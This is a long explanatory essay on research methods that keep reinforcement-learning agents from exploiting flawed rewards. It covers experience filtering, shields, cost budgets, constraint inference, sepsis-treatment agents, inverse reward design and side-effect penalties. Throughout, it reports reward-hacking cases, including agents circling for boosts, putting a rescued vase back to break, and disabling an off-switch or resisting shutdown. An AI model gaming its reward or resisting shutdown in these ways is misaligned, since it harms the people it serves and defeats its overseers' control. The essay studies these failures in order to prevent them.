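Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the experiences an agent learns from instead of limiting how far it departs from trusted behaviour. When the agent receives an unexpected reward, their method simulates further training with and without that experience. It then scores both policies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In the world with the switch, training on the inflated rewards would lead the agent to collect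 rocks. Rocks are still worthless under its current estimates, so the agent rejects the experience.

The method needs some initial data without any hacking, but no trusted policy. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with it did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks. Much of the benefit may come from the initial data, since even without any filter, an agent that kept using the reward model learned from that data did equally well in five of the seven tasks. In one of the other two, where the supervisor is sometimes away, the unfiltered agent learned to hack.

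The filter does nothing if the agent's initial estimates already favour the hack. In one boat-racing game, an agent earned points for collecting boosts and learned to go in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Boosts would have earned points in the initial data too, so the reward for collecting them would not be unexpected. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly describes limits on departure from trusted behaviour as a central defence that does not repair an unreliable reward.

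## Constraints that state which actions are reasonable

A limit on departure from trusted behaviour does not distinguish a laser from an acid bath if surgeons have used neither. People who know the difference can state it as a constraint, a condition that an action must meet no matter how much reward breaking it would earn. Engineers can write constraints by hand, or an algorithm can infer them from what experts avoid. Drug dosing for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example of hand-written constraints applied to hospital records.

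### Limits, masks and shields

The simplest constraint limits the size of an action. In the earlier dosing example, the agent gave the maximum dose of 12 because its reward kept rising, although the patient's health declined beyond dose 5. A limit of 6 would bring the patient's health to 24, one point below the best possible result, so whoever sets the limit needs to know only roughly where the harm begins. However, a size limit doesn't prevent small actions that cause serious harm, such as pouring acid, which takes little force.

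Engineers can also limit how much an action may change between steps. If the last dose was 2 and the dose may change by at most 1, an agent aiming for 12 can give only 3 now. It will still reach 12 in ten steps unless a separate limit caps the dose, but doctors have time to notice the increase.

When the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, a mask can remove the forbidden ones. The mask has to apply during training as well as when the agent acts. In the earlier example, the mistaken value of 20 for a tenfold radiation dose raised the value of a scan from 6.2 to 17. If a mask removed that dose only when the agent acted, the agent would never give the dose but would still overrate the scan.

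Some actions break no rule themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) handles such cases with a shield, a program computed in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The paper's example is a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

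The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 99. It keeps the valve open when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could lower it by 3 litres. The algorithm finds these limits by treating the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the worst flows that the model permits. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every violation afterwards.

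Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the model covers everything the environment can do, and that the shield forbids only what it must under that model. If the model is incomplete, the agent could still break the rule. For example, if the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

A shield can work as a mask, giving the agent a list of safe actions, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one. If the agent is still learning, its developers can either penalize it for choosing an action that the shield replaced, or give that action the reward that the replacement earned. The second option gives the agent no reason to stop proposing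 unsafe actions, and even a penalty does not guarantee that it will stop, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The proof covers only the written rule. The tank's shield would let the water boil because its rule doesn't mention temperature, and a ban on acid would still allow the surgical agent to use lye. An agent that searches for the highest score is likely to find any gaps in the rules.

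### Budgets on average cost

All of these rules apply to every single action. A constrained Markov decision process instead assigns each action a cost as well as a reward and limits the average cost:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ budget

This suits costs that matter only in total, such as fuel or wear on a motor, and the cost can also measure side effects or distance from a reference policy. Algorithms commonly turn the budget into a penalty with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent then maximises

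average reward − λ · (average cost − budget)

while the algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the budget. People therefore choose a budget, and the algorithm looks for the penalty weight that enforces it.

A budget can permit a rare extreme action that a limit on each step would forbid. Suppose the hospital in the dosing example considers every dose above 6 unsafe. It could forbid these doses, or give each one a cost of 1 and set a budget of 0.01. It could also set the cost to the square of the amount above 6, so that a dose of 7 has a cost of 1 and a dose of 12 has a cost of 36.

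| Constraint | What the agent gives | Average reward | Health of the worst-off patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 to everyone | 74 | −24 |
| No dose above 6 | 6 to everyone | 38 | 24 |
| Cost of 1 per dose above 6, budget 0.01 | 6 to 99% of patients, 12 to 1% | 38.36 | −24 |
| Cost equal to the squared excess, budget 0.01 | 6.1 to everyone | 38.6 | 23.8 |

With a cost of 1 per unsafe dose, 100 of 10,000 patients get dose 12. The agent chooses the maximum dose because dose 7 would use as much of the budget and earn less. Dose 12 earns 36 points more than dose 6, so λ moves towards 36. The agent chooses dose 12 for everyone when λ is below 36 and for no one when it is above. During training the policy may swing between the two, so a copy saved at the wrong moment could give every patient dose 12 even if the average over all of training met the budget.

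Because the cost is squared, exceeding the limit slightly for every patient adds less to the average cost than exceeding it greatly for a few. This discourages extreme doses only while their reward stays moderate. If an error gave dose 12 a reward of a million, the agent would maximize its reward by giving that dose to one patient in 3,600, for an average cost of exactly 0.01. The limit on each dose would still hold, because it applies whatever the reward is.

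### Inferring a ban from what experts avoid

Experts also follow rules that nobody has written down. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer such rules from demonstrations. They assume that the experts' reward is known and that experts favour routes with a high reward, though not perfectly. If nothing is off limits, the probability of a route is

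P(route) = e^(reward of the route) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all possible routes. A ban removes some routes from this sum, which makes Z smaller and every remaining route more probable. The ban that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated route.

This combines an OOD test with a reward test. It treats behaviour as forbidden if the experts never show it but would often have shown it had it been allowed.

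Suppose a robot in a three-by-three grid has to get from the left end of the middle row to the right end. It can move up, down or right, never enters a cell twice, and loses one point per move, which leaves nine possible routes. The direct route through the centre takes two moves and has a probability of 54%. Six routes take four moves and have a probability of 7.3% each, and two take six moves and have a probability of 1% each. Ten people demonstrate the task, five along the top row and five along the bottom row.

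| Cell | Expected routes that use it | Demonstrations that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 85% | 0 of 10 |
| Middle of the top row | 24% | 5 of 10 |
| Middle of the bottom row | 24% | 5 of 10 |
| Each corner | 16% | 5 of 10 |

The method bans the centre, which leaves only the top and bottom routes. Each now has a probability of 50% instead of 7.3%, so the ten demonstrations together become about 200 million times more probable.

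Scobee and Sastry point out that if the method could ban any combination of states and actions, the best explanation would always be to ban everything the experts did not do. The reward test would then have no effect, leaving only the OOD test. They therefore add one simple ban at a time, on a single state, action or feature of the environment. They stop when the next ban would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrated and predicted routes by less than a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the alternative of subtracting a penalty for the number of bans.

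Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. Under the inferred bans, a walker would be unlikely to enter any part of the obstacle, but the bans also included three cells where there was no obstacle. The researchers had estimated the walkers' reward from earlier walks through the same space without the obstacle, which reduced the risk of mistaking an ordinary preference for a rule.

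### Untried or forbidden

With few demonstrations, the method can easily ban an allowed action that nobody happened to try. Suppose three people demonstrate the grid task and all take the top row. After banning the centre, the method predicts that half of all routes will use the bottom row. Nobody used it, so banning one of its cells reduces the KL divergence by 0.69, far above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their examples. Yet if both rows were allowed, three people would all choose the top row one time in eight. With ten people the chance would be about one in a thousand, but the reduction would still be 0.69, because the stopping rule depends only on the proportions of routes, not on the number of people.

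In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, more demonstrations led to fewer false bans, but more demonstrations of the same kind would not help in the cancer example. The laser scores higher than the scalpel and no surgeon has used it, so it fails both tests, as acid does. The inference assumes that the experts could have taken the action and knew what it would achieve, so it wrongly treats surgeons who have no laser as avoiding it. Here the reward test makes matters worse, because it first bans the untried actions that look best.

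New demonstrations help if they are chosen to settle the question. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that picks the start and goal positions where a demonstration would most reduce uncertainty about a constraint. In the grid, it could pick the bottom left corner as the start, which makes the bottom row the shortest path, at three moves. If the demonstrator takes that path, the row is allowed. If they take the five-move detour along the top, a ban becomes more plausible. The equivalent in surgery is to give surgeons a laser and see whether they use it.

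The method can also miss real bans. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the true rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The method did not infer this because the goal was on the right, so people would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. The omission would not affect an agent with the same goal, but an agent with a goal in the upper left would need the missing rule. The method can also only find bans that every demonstration obeys, so if one person carelessly crosses the centre of the grid, it cannot ban the centre.

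A further problem is that experts also avoid situations that could lead to danger. Careful drivers, for example, never approach a cliff at high speed. An algorithm that learns from them may therefore ban fast approaches as well as going over the edge. This works for a car with the same brakes, but a car with weaker brakes would need the ban to start farther from the cliff.

Later research has extended constraint inference to problems with too many states to list. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes Scobee and Sastry's formula as its starting point. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common procedure:

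1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the states that this policy visits from those that the experts visit.
3. Use the classifier as the new constraint, and repeat.

The classifier is an OOD detector whose unfamiliar examples come from a reward-seeking agent, so it learns to recognise the unfamiliar behaviour that reward encourages. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train a policy to imitate the demonstrations and obey the constraints they reveal. They report that it can handle several kinds of constraint at once. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies constraint learning to a quadcopter and a swimming robot, which use a learned rule to avoid collisions on the way to their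 goals.

### Rare doses for sepsis patients

Patients with sepsis often have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, an agent that learned from intensive care records to recommend doses of both. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and chooses one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Its reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

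The agent's developers had already used the data to constrain it, by removing any action that doctors had taken fewer than five times in a given state. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) told critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the agent therefore chooses only among decisions that doctors make relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

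Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the system and examined the 100 states where doctors had least often taken the action it recommended. Doctors had taken that action 1.5% of the time on average in these states, which made up 26% of the transitions in the training data. Their most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of the states, but the system recommended one in 87, and in 49 of those 87 the dose was large.

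Ji and colleagues inspected the records of one patient who was recovering well from heart surgery. Her doctors had reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors and were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. The agent recommended restarting fluids and vasopressors, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. The same patient state occurred 632 times in the data. Doctors most often gave almost no fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients treated this way survived. Only six patients had received the treatment the agent recommended, and all six survived.

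With rewards of 100 and −100, the common treatment averages 84 and the rare one 100, so the agent prefers the rare one. But if both treatments had the same survival rate of 92%, there would still be a 60% chance that all six patients given the rare one survived. The minimum of five cases was too low to prevent this error. A requirement that doctors choose an action at least 1% of the time would have narrowly excluded the rare treatment, since six cases out of 632 is 0.95%.

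Masking actions that are absent from the data also makes an agent seem to agree more with doctors. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), the agent could not recommend vasopressors in states where no doctor had given them. It disagreed with doctors less about vasopressors than about fluids, which the paper attributes partly to this restriction.

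Other critics worried that the system would recommend too little treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained their own version on 5,366 patients and found that it recommended no treatment for one patient during long periods of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single case proves little.

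Jeter and colleagues' objection to the four-hour intervals is stronger. Vasopressors work almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can fall, and recover after treatment, within one interval. The record may show that a patient with normal blood pressure received a vasopressor, and the agent may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. An OOD detector that used the same records would classify this treatment as in-distribution.

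### Adding doctors' rules to the policy

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, studied changes in vasopressor dose. Doctors normally change the dose gradually, because a sudden increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse. Jia and colleagues trained an agent with the AI Clinician's 25 actions but a different learning method. They counted how many of 2,160 test patients would have the largest possible dose change, between no vasopressor and the highest level, in a single step.

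They then gave the agent a comparison of the current dose with the previous one, and added a penalty to the training loss for the largest jump in dose.

| | Doctors | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the largest jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified agent still makes the jump for three times as many patients as the doctors. A mask that allowed only smaller changes would have reduced the number to zero, but it would also have ruled out the jumps that doctors made for 57 patients, some of which may have been justified. The fall in estimated reward does not necessarily mean that patients would do worse, because the estimates come from a model fitted to the same records. Jia and colleagues made both changes at once, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

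In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) wrote four rules for the AI Clinician, based on expert opinion and medical literature. They then checked how often doctors had broken these rules.

| Situation | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
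| High blood pressure | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% |

Over 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the original AI Clinician made 20,079. Festor and colleagues retrained the agent with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, which lowered its total to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made. Most of the agent's unsafe decisions remained, though the researchers consider this a successful demonstration. The agent can still choose an unsafe action when the estimated gain in survival, worth up to 200 points, outweighs the penalty. Some unsafe decisions may also occur because the agent recommends the same action for everyone in a state, including patients whose blood pressure is unusually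 low for that state. A mask that blocked unsafe actions based on each patient's actual measurements would have prevented all of these decisions.

It is less clear whether a mask would be better for patients. Doctors broke the first rule in more than half of the cases where it applied, mostly with patients who were less ill in other respects. Festor and colleagues note that experts have no clear threshold for low blood pressure, and suggest that the doctors may have tolerated it deliberately in these patients. If so, a mask would force treatment on some patients who do not need it, whereas a penalty would let the agent break an uncertain rule when there is strong evidence of benefit.

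### Newer studies of sepsis agents

Another way to constrain an agent is to let it make only one kind of decision. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already receiving the standard one. It cannot choose a dose, so it cannot recommend an extreme one. In records from 227 US hospitals not used in training, it would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with the 31% whose doctors did. When doctors' decisions matched its advice, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

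That result comes from past records, not a trial, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain some of it. Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for this in several ways, and the result was consistent across the outside datasets. But the 87% shows how far an agent can depart from normal practice even when each decision is unremarkable.

Researchers have also begun to test the AI Clinician with doctors. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* record describes a passive evaluation in working intensive care units. In the pilot study AI Clinician XP2, listed on MedPath, doctors at two London hospital trusts judge whether each recommended dose is appropriate, too high or too low, and say whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. These answers measure unreasonableness more directly than any comparison with past doses. However, they may not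 be fully independent of the advice, since seeing a recommendation can influence a decision. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies this influence.

### Rules and rarity on the same decisions

The sepsis studies let us compare rules and OOD scores on the same kinds of decision. For example, a hospital could use Festor and colleagues' four rules, a ban on Jia and colleagues' largest jump, and an OOD score that flags any action doctors take less than 1% of the time in the patient's state.

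| Decision | Rules | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting fluids and vasopressors for the patient recovering from heart surgery | Pass | Flag |
| Leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated | Flag | Pass |
| Going from no vasopressor to the highest level in one step | Flag | Depends on whether the state includes the last dose |
| Starting vasopressin in 87% of patients in septic shock | Pass | Pass |

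The agent's decision for the heart patient falls just within the rules. It recommended 848 millilitres of fluid over four hours, or 212 per hour, and the rule against excessive fluid applies only above 240 per hour. The vasopressor dose was a fifth of the level that the rules define as dangerous. To write a rule that catches this decision, someone would have had to anticipate that an agent might treat a recovering patient for shock. The OOD score can catch it without anyone anticipating it, because hardly any doctor had treated such a patient that way.

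The second row shows the opposite problem. Doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated so often that no reasonable threshold would flag the practice. Constraint inference could not learn a rule against it either, because the demonstrations break that rule thousands of times. If the practice is a mistake, correcting it requires knowledge from outside the records.

Using both checks would catch the first three decisions, but doctors would also have to handle false alarms from both. Neither check would flag the use of vasopressin, because each decision to start it is common and breaks no rule. Comparing whole policies would reveal the difference from normal practice, but finding out whether patients benefit would take a clinical trial.

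## Judging an unusual action by its consequences

A rule against using acid in surgery works only if someone thought to write it, and an OOD score flags lasers as well as acid. Another approach is to judge an action by its results. Laser surgery may be new, but the patient wakes up, goes home and is alive years later, as after successful surgery with a scalpel. DOSER applies a simple version of this idea by checking whether an unusual action leads to a familiar state. Other methods compare many features of the outcome, account for other rewards the designers may have intended, or measure which options the action removes.

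### Keeping what usually accompanies success

The cancer example comes from Stuart Armstrong's *If I were a well-intentioned AI* (2020), a series of blog posts about how an AI system should reason when it is trying to do what people want without knowing exactly what that is. Armstrong suggests that the system look at follow-up data on the patients and list the features that tend to accompany a high score. These might include surviving the operation, being alive some years later, thanking the surgeon, paying more tax, complaining about pain and developing dementia. People want only the first two. Tax and dementia accompany a high score because patients who live longer pay more tax and have more time to develop dementia. Complaints about pain do so because patients whose operation failed have more serious problems to complain about.

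The system cannot distinguish the wanted features from the others, so it tries to preserve them all. It maximises the score while keeping the joint distribution of the features close to the one found after successful operations. The following table uses invented figures.

| | Successful scalpel operation | Laser | Acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives the operation | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| Alive after five years | 80% | 90% | 0% |
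| Thanks the surgeon | 85% | 88% | 0% |
| Complains about pain | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| Develops dementia | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| Total difference from scalpel, in points | 0 | 50 | 333 |
| Score | 8 | 10 | 20 |

Armstrong gives no formula for the distance between distributions. A simple choice is to add up the differences in percentage points, as in the table, and let the system maximise

score − λ · total difference

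With λ = 0.037, the scalpel gets 8, the laser 8.15 and acid 7.7, so the system chooses the laser.

However, checking the frequency of each outcome separately is not enough. Suppose the system dissolves its patients in acid and forges thank-you letters from 85% of them. The total difference for acid falls from 333 to 248, its result rises to 10.8, and the system chooses acid. The joint distribution reveals the problem, because no patient in the records both died and later thanked the surgeon.

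The method also preserves things that nobody wants. Laser patients complain about pain less often than scalpel patients, and the method counts this as a difference of 35 points. The system could raise the laser's result from 8.15 to 9.4 by hurting more laser patients. Armstrong acknowledges this problem and expects such a system to cause unnecessary pain, keep the risk of dementia from falling, and prod patients to say thank you and fill out their tax returns.

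The remedy is to ask people which features may change. They can also describe imaginary operations that would be better than any in the records, such as a cheap one with no pain and a quick discharge. Even with permission to reduce pain, the system should stop well before permanently sedating a patient, because freedom from pain normally accompanies other signs of a good life, which a sedated patient would lack. Armstrong also wants the system to begin with small changes and seek feedback before making larger ones. It should treat the answers with some caution, since people may approve an option only because the system described it attractively.

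More fundamentally, the comparison covers only the features that somebody measured. If the hospital had recorded only whether the cancer returned and whether the patient needed another operation, acid would match the best surgeons perfectly. Similarly, a five-year follow-up would miss damage that appears after ten years. No patient has had the laser or acid treatment, so the columns for both have to come from a predictive model, which could wrongly predict that acid would act like a harmless antiseptic.

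### How much change to allow

In the example, the system chooses the laser only if λ is between about 0.035 and 0.04. Below that range it chooses acid, and above it the scalpel, imitating the surgeons. Human advice makes λ much easier to choose. If people say that pain may fall, the system can ignore the pain row, and the total differences become 15 for the laser and 273 for acid. The system then chooses the laser for any λ between 0.039 and 0.133.

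A quantilizer has a similar setting, the fraction q of trusted actions from which it chooses. Armstrong objects that people have no guide to the right value of q, because they would have to guess both how much harm the system could do by maximising its score and how low its target must be to prevent that harm. A limit on outcomes is easier to discuss. For example, a doctor can say whether it matters if five-year survival rises by 10 points or complaints about pain fall by 35, but may have no opinion on whether q should be 0.01 or 0.001.

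The quantilizer's advantage is that it guarantees a limit even on harms nobody has thought of, whereas keeping a list of features stable guarantees nothing about features missing from the list. Armstrong's proposal is also only a sketch, with no experiment to show how well a system could find the right features or questions.

### A stated reward as evidence

A system can also be cautious about the score itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward is therefore evidence of what they want in those situations, but provides little evidence of what they want in others. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests the robot on maps of grass and dirt, but it later encounters lava, which her reward does not cover.

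Their model assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true reward that the resulting behaviour earns in training)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is higher for designers who are better at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the stated one. Suppose lava might be worth −10, 0 or +5 per cell. The training maps contain no lava, so its value doesn't affect the reward earned there, and the stated reward fits all three possibilities equally well. The robot learns a lot about grass but remains as uncertain about lava as before.

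The robot then picks the route whose lowest plausible reward is highest. If each move subtracts 1 from the reward, a 4-move route that crosses one lava cell could total −14, −4 or +1, depending on the reward for crossing lava. An 8-move detour totals −8 in all three cases, so the robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and in the test maps 5% of the cells were lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

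- **Missing terrain.** The robot could recognise lava, but the designer had never considered what it was worth.
- **Conflicting sensors.** Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot received 50 numbers per cell and had no indicator for lava. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of the known terrains.
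- **Classified observations.** A classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target first assigned each cell to one of them.

A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it. When its sensors conflicted, the cautious robot went to the target that both recognised. Results with raw observations were similar to those of the first two versions, so the robot did not need a label for the danger. All methods did much worse with classified observations, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before the robot reasoned about it.

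The robot was safer when it took the worst plausible reward separately for each step instead of using one worst-case reward for the whole route. Its sample of plausible rewards then only had to include one that penalised lava, rather than one that was pessimistic about every terrain at once. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, lists both options, along with comparing each state's reward to that of a baseline.

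How the surgical system would apply this depends on how it describes an operation. The following rewards are all consistent with records in which surgeons used only scalpels:

| Possible true reward | Scalpel | Laser | Acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cancerous cells | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Few cancerous cells in a living patient | 8 | 10 | −100 |
| Few cancerous cells, without vaporising tissue | 8 | −30 | 20 |
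| Worst case | 8 | −30 | −100 |

If the system considers only the first two, it chooses the laser, whose worst case is 10. If it considers all three, it goes back to the scalpel, because no record shows whether people mind vaporised tissue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, where the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that asking the designer about such cases will be essential. Armstrong likewise hopes that a system can gradually become less cautious by asking questions.

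The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, among the possibilities it considers. It assumes that the stated reward is right for the training environment, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. That holds for the surgeons' records, where fewer cancerous cells meant healthier patients, but not for the traffic agent that learned to stop on the ramp, since stopping raised the average speed in training too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) deals with that case by correcting the reward, using people's comparisons of the behaviour it produces with the behaviour of a reference policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead makes the agent learn less from rewards that are likely to be badly wrong.

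### Penalties for closing off options

Side-effect penalties require no list of possible rewards. They rest on the idea that most bad outcomes destroy options, whatever people turn out to want. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a total reward of

task reward − β · d(current state, baseline state)

where the baseline is a state for comparison, such as the one that would have resulted had the agent done nothing, and d measures how much worse the current state is. A robot that crosses a room should go around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps. A robot that makes an omelette should still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

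Their measure, relative reachability, starts from how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

R(x; y) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps on the quickest route, and R is 0 if there is no route. (If outcomes are random, R is the best expected value of this quantity.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

d = average of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

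Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four possible states. With γ = 1, all four are reachable while both vases are intact, two after the agent breaks one vase, and one after it breaks both. The penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the other.

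Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards besides its task. If Qᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary reward i, the agent maximises

task reward − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping the floor clean and making widgets, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing now. A shortcut that spills paint would lower these values to 4 and 9. The changes add up to 7, which is 35% of the original 20. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.23 points, so the robot takes the shortcut only if doing so gains it more than that.

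The auxiliary goals need not resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in one task. They explain this by noting that many goals depend on the same things. A broken machine, for example, makes almost any goal in a factory harder to achieve.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve nearly all its goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues mention the disadvantage that the agent also has less reason to make improvements.

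### What would have happened otherwise

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of measure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a baseline in this research is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. Each of the common baselines leads to a different kind of mistake.

| Baseline | Compares the present with | Typical mistake |
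|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The situation when the agent began | Takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
| Inaction | What would have happened had the agent never acted | Rescues a vase from the belt, collects the reward, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | What would have happened without the latest action | Opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open |

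Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small grid worlds. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and a version of AUP's measure led the agent to take the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions put the vase back. Only the stepwise baseline avoided both mistakes with either measure. In a third world, the simpler measure made the agent push a box irretrievably into a corner, whatever the baseline. The researchers chose the penalty weight using a hidden score for the designers' true preferences, so the results show the penalties at their best.

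Turner and colleagues tested agents in five worlds, where an agent could trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt or block a pallet on its way to someone. AUP with the stepwise baseline produced the best outcome in all five, while an agent without a penalty failed in three. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed in the off-switch and vase worlds, but they expect it would have passed with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. A follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), applied AUP to four tasks in SafeLife, a much larger game with patterns that grow and change by themselves. One random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects with modest overhead.

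The stepwise baseline can still fail to discourage serious harm. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing. If the penalty covers predicted future effects, the agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. The collision is then the default outcome, so hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty, and braking may even incur one.

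Krakovna suggests going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent only while the task stays done, for example for as long as the vase is intact, so that it gains nothing by putting the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent which keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They also point out that doing nothing may be dangerous, as it is for a car on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues had raised a related case in which a car on a winding road would crash if the agent stopped acting at any moment, so the agent could spill coffee in the car without a penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding the agent for remaining able to carry out other tasks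 later.

### A patient who would have died anyway

A side-effect penalty should treat the laser much like the scalpel, because both remove the tumour and leave the patient alive. The laser's novelty does not add to the penalty. Acid would kill the patient, making every state that requires a living patient unreachable, so relative reachability with the stepwise baseline should penalise it heavily.

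The inaction baseline gives a worse result. Suppose an untreated patient would die within a year. After that year, the patient is dead in the baseline too, so the penalty for having used acid largely disappears. But a successful operation keeps the world different from the baseline for as long as the patient lives. If the measure penalises any change, the agent has a reason to remove the tumour, collect its reward and then let the patient die, just as it put the vase back on the belt.

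AUP may also miss the patient's death, because it measures what the agent itself can achieve. If the auxiliary goals concern only the position of a surgical robot's arm, acid changes none of their values. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of both AUP and the future-task method, and proposes protecting the future of the person affected instead. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner accepts part of the point, noting that an agent could break vases on the other side of the planet without changing its own options, and that counting lost options doesn't show whether people care more about cats or pigeons. Turner thinks preventing such harm will require information about what things mean to people, but preventing an agent from seizing power may not require it.

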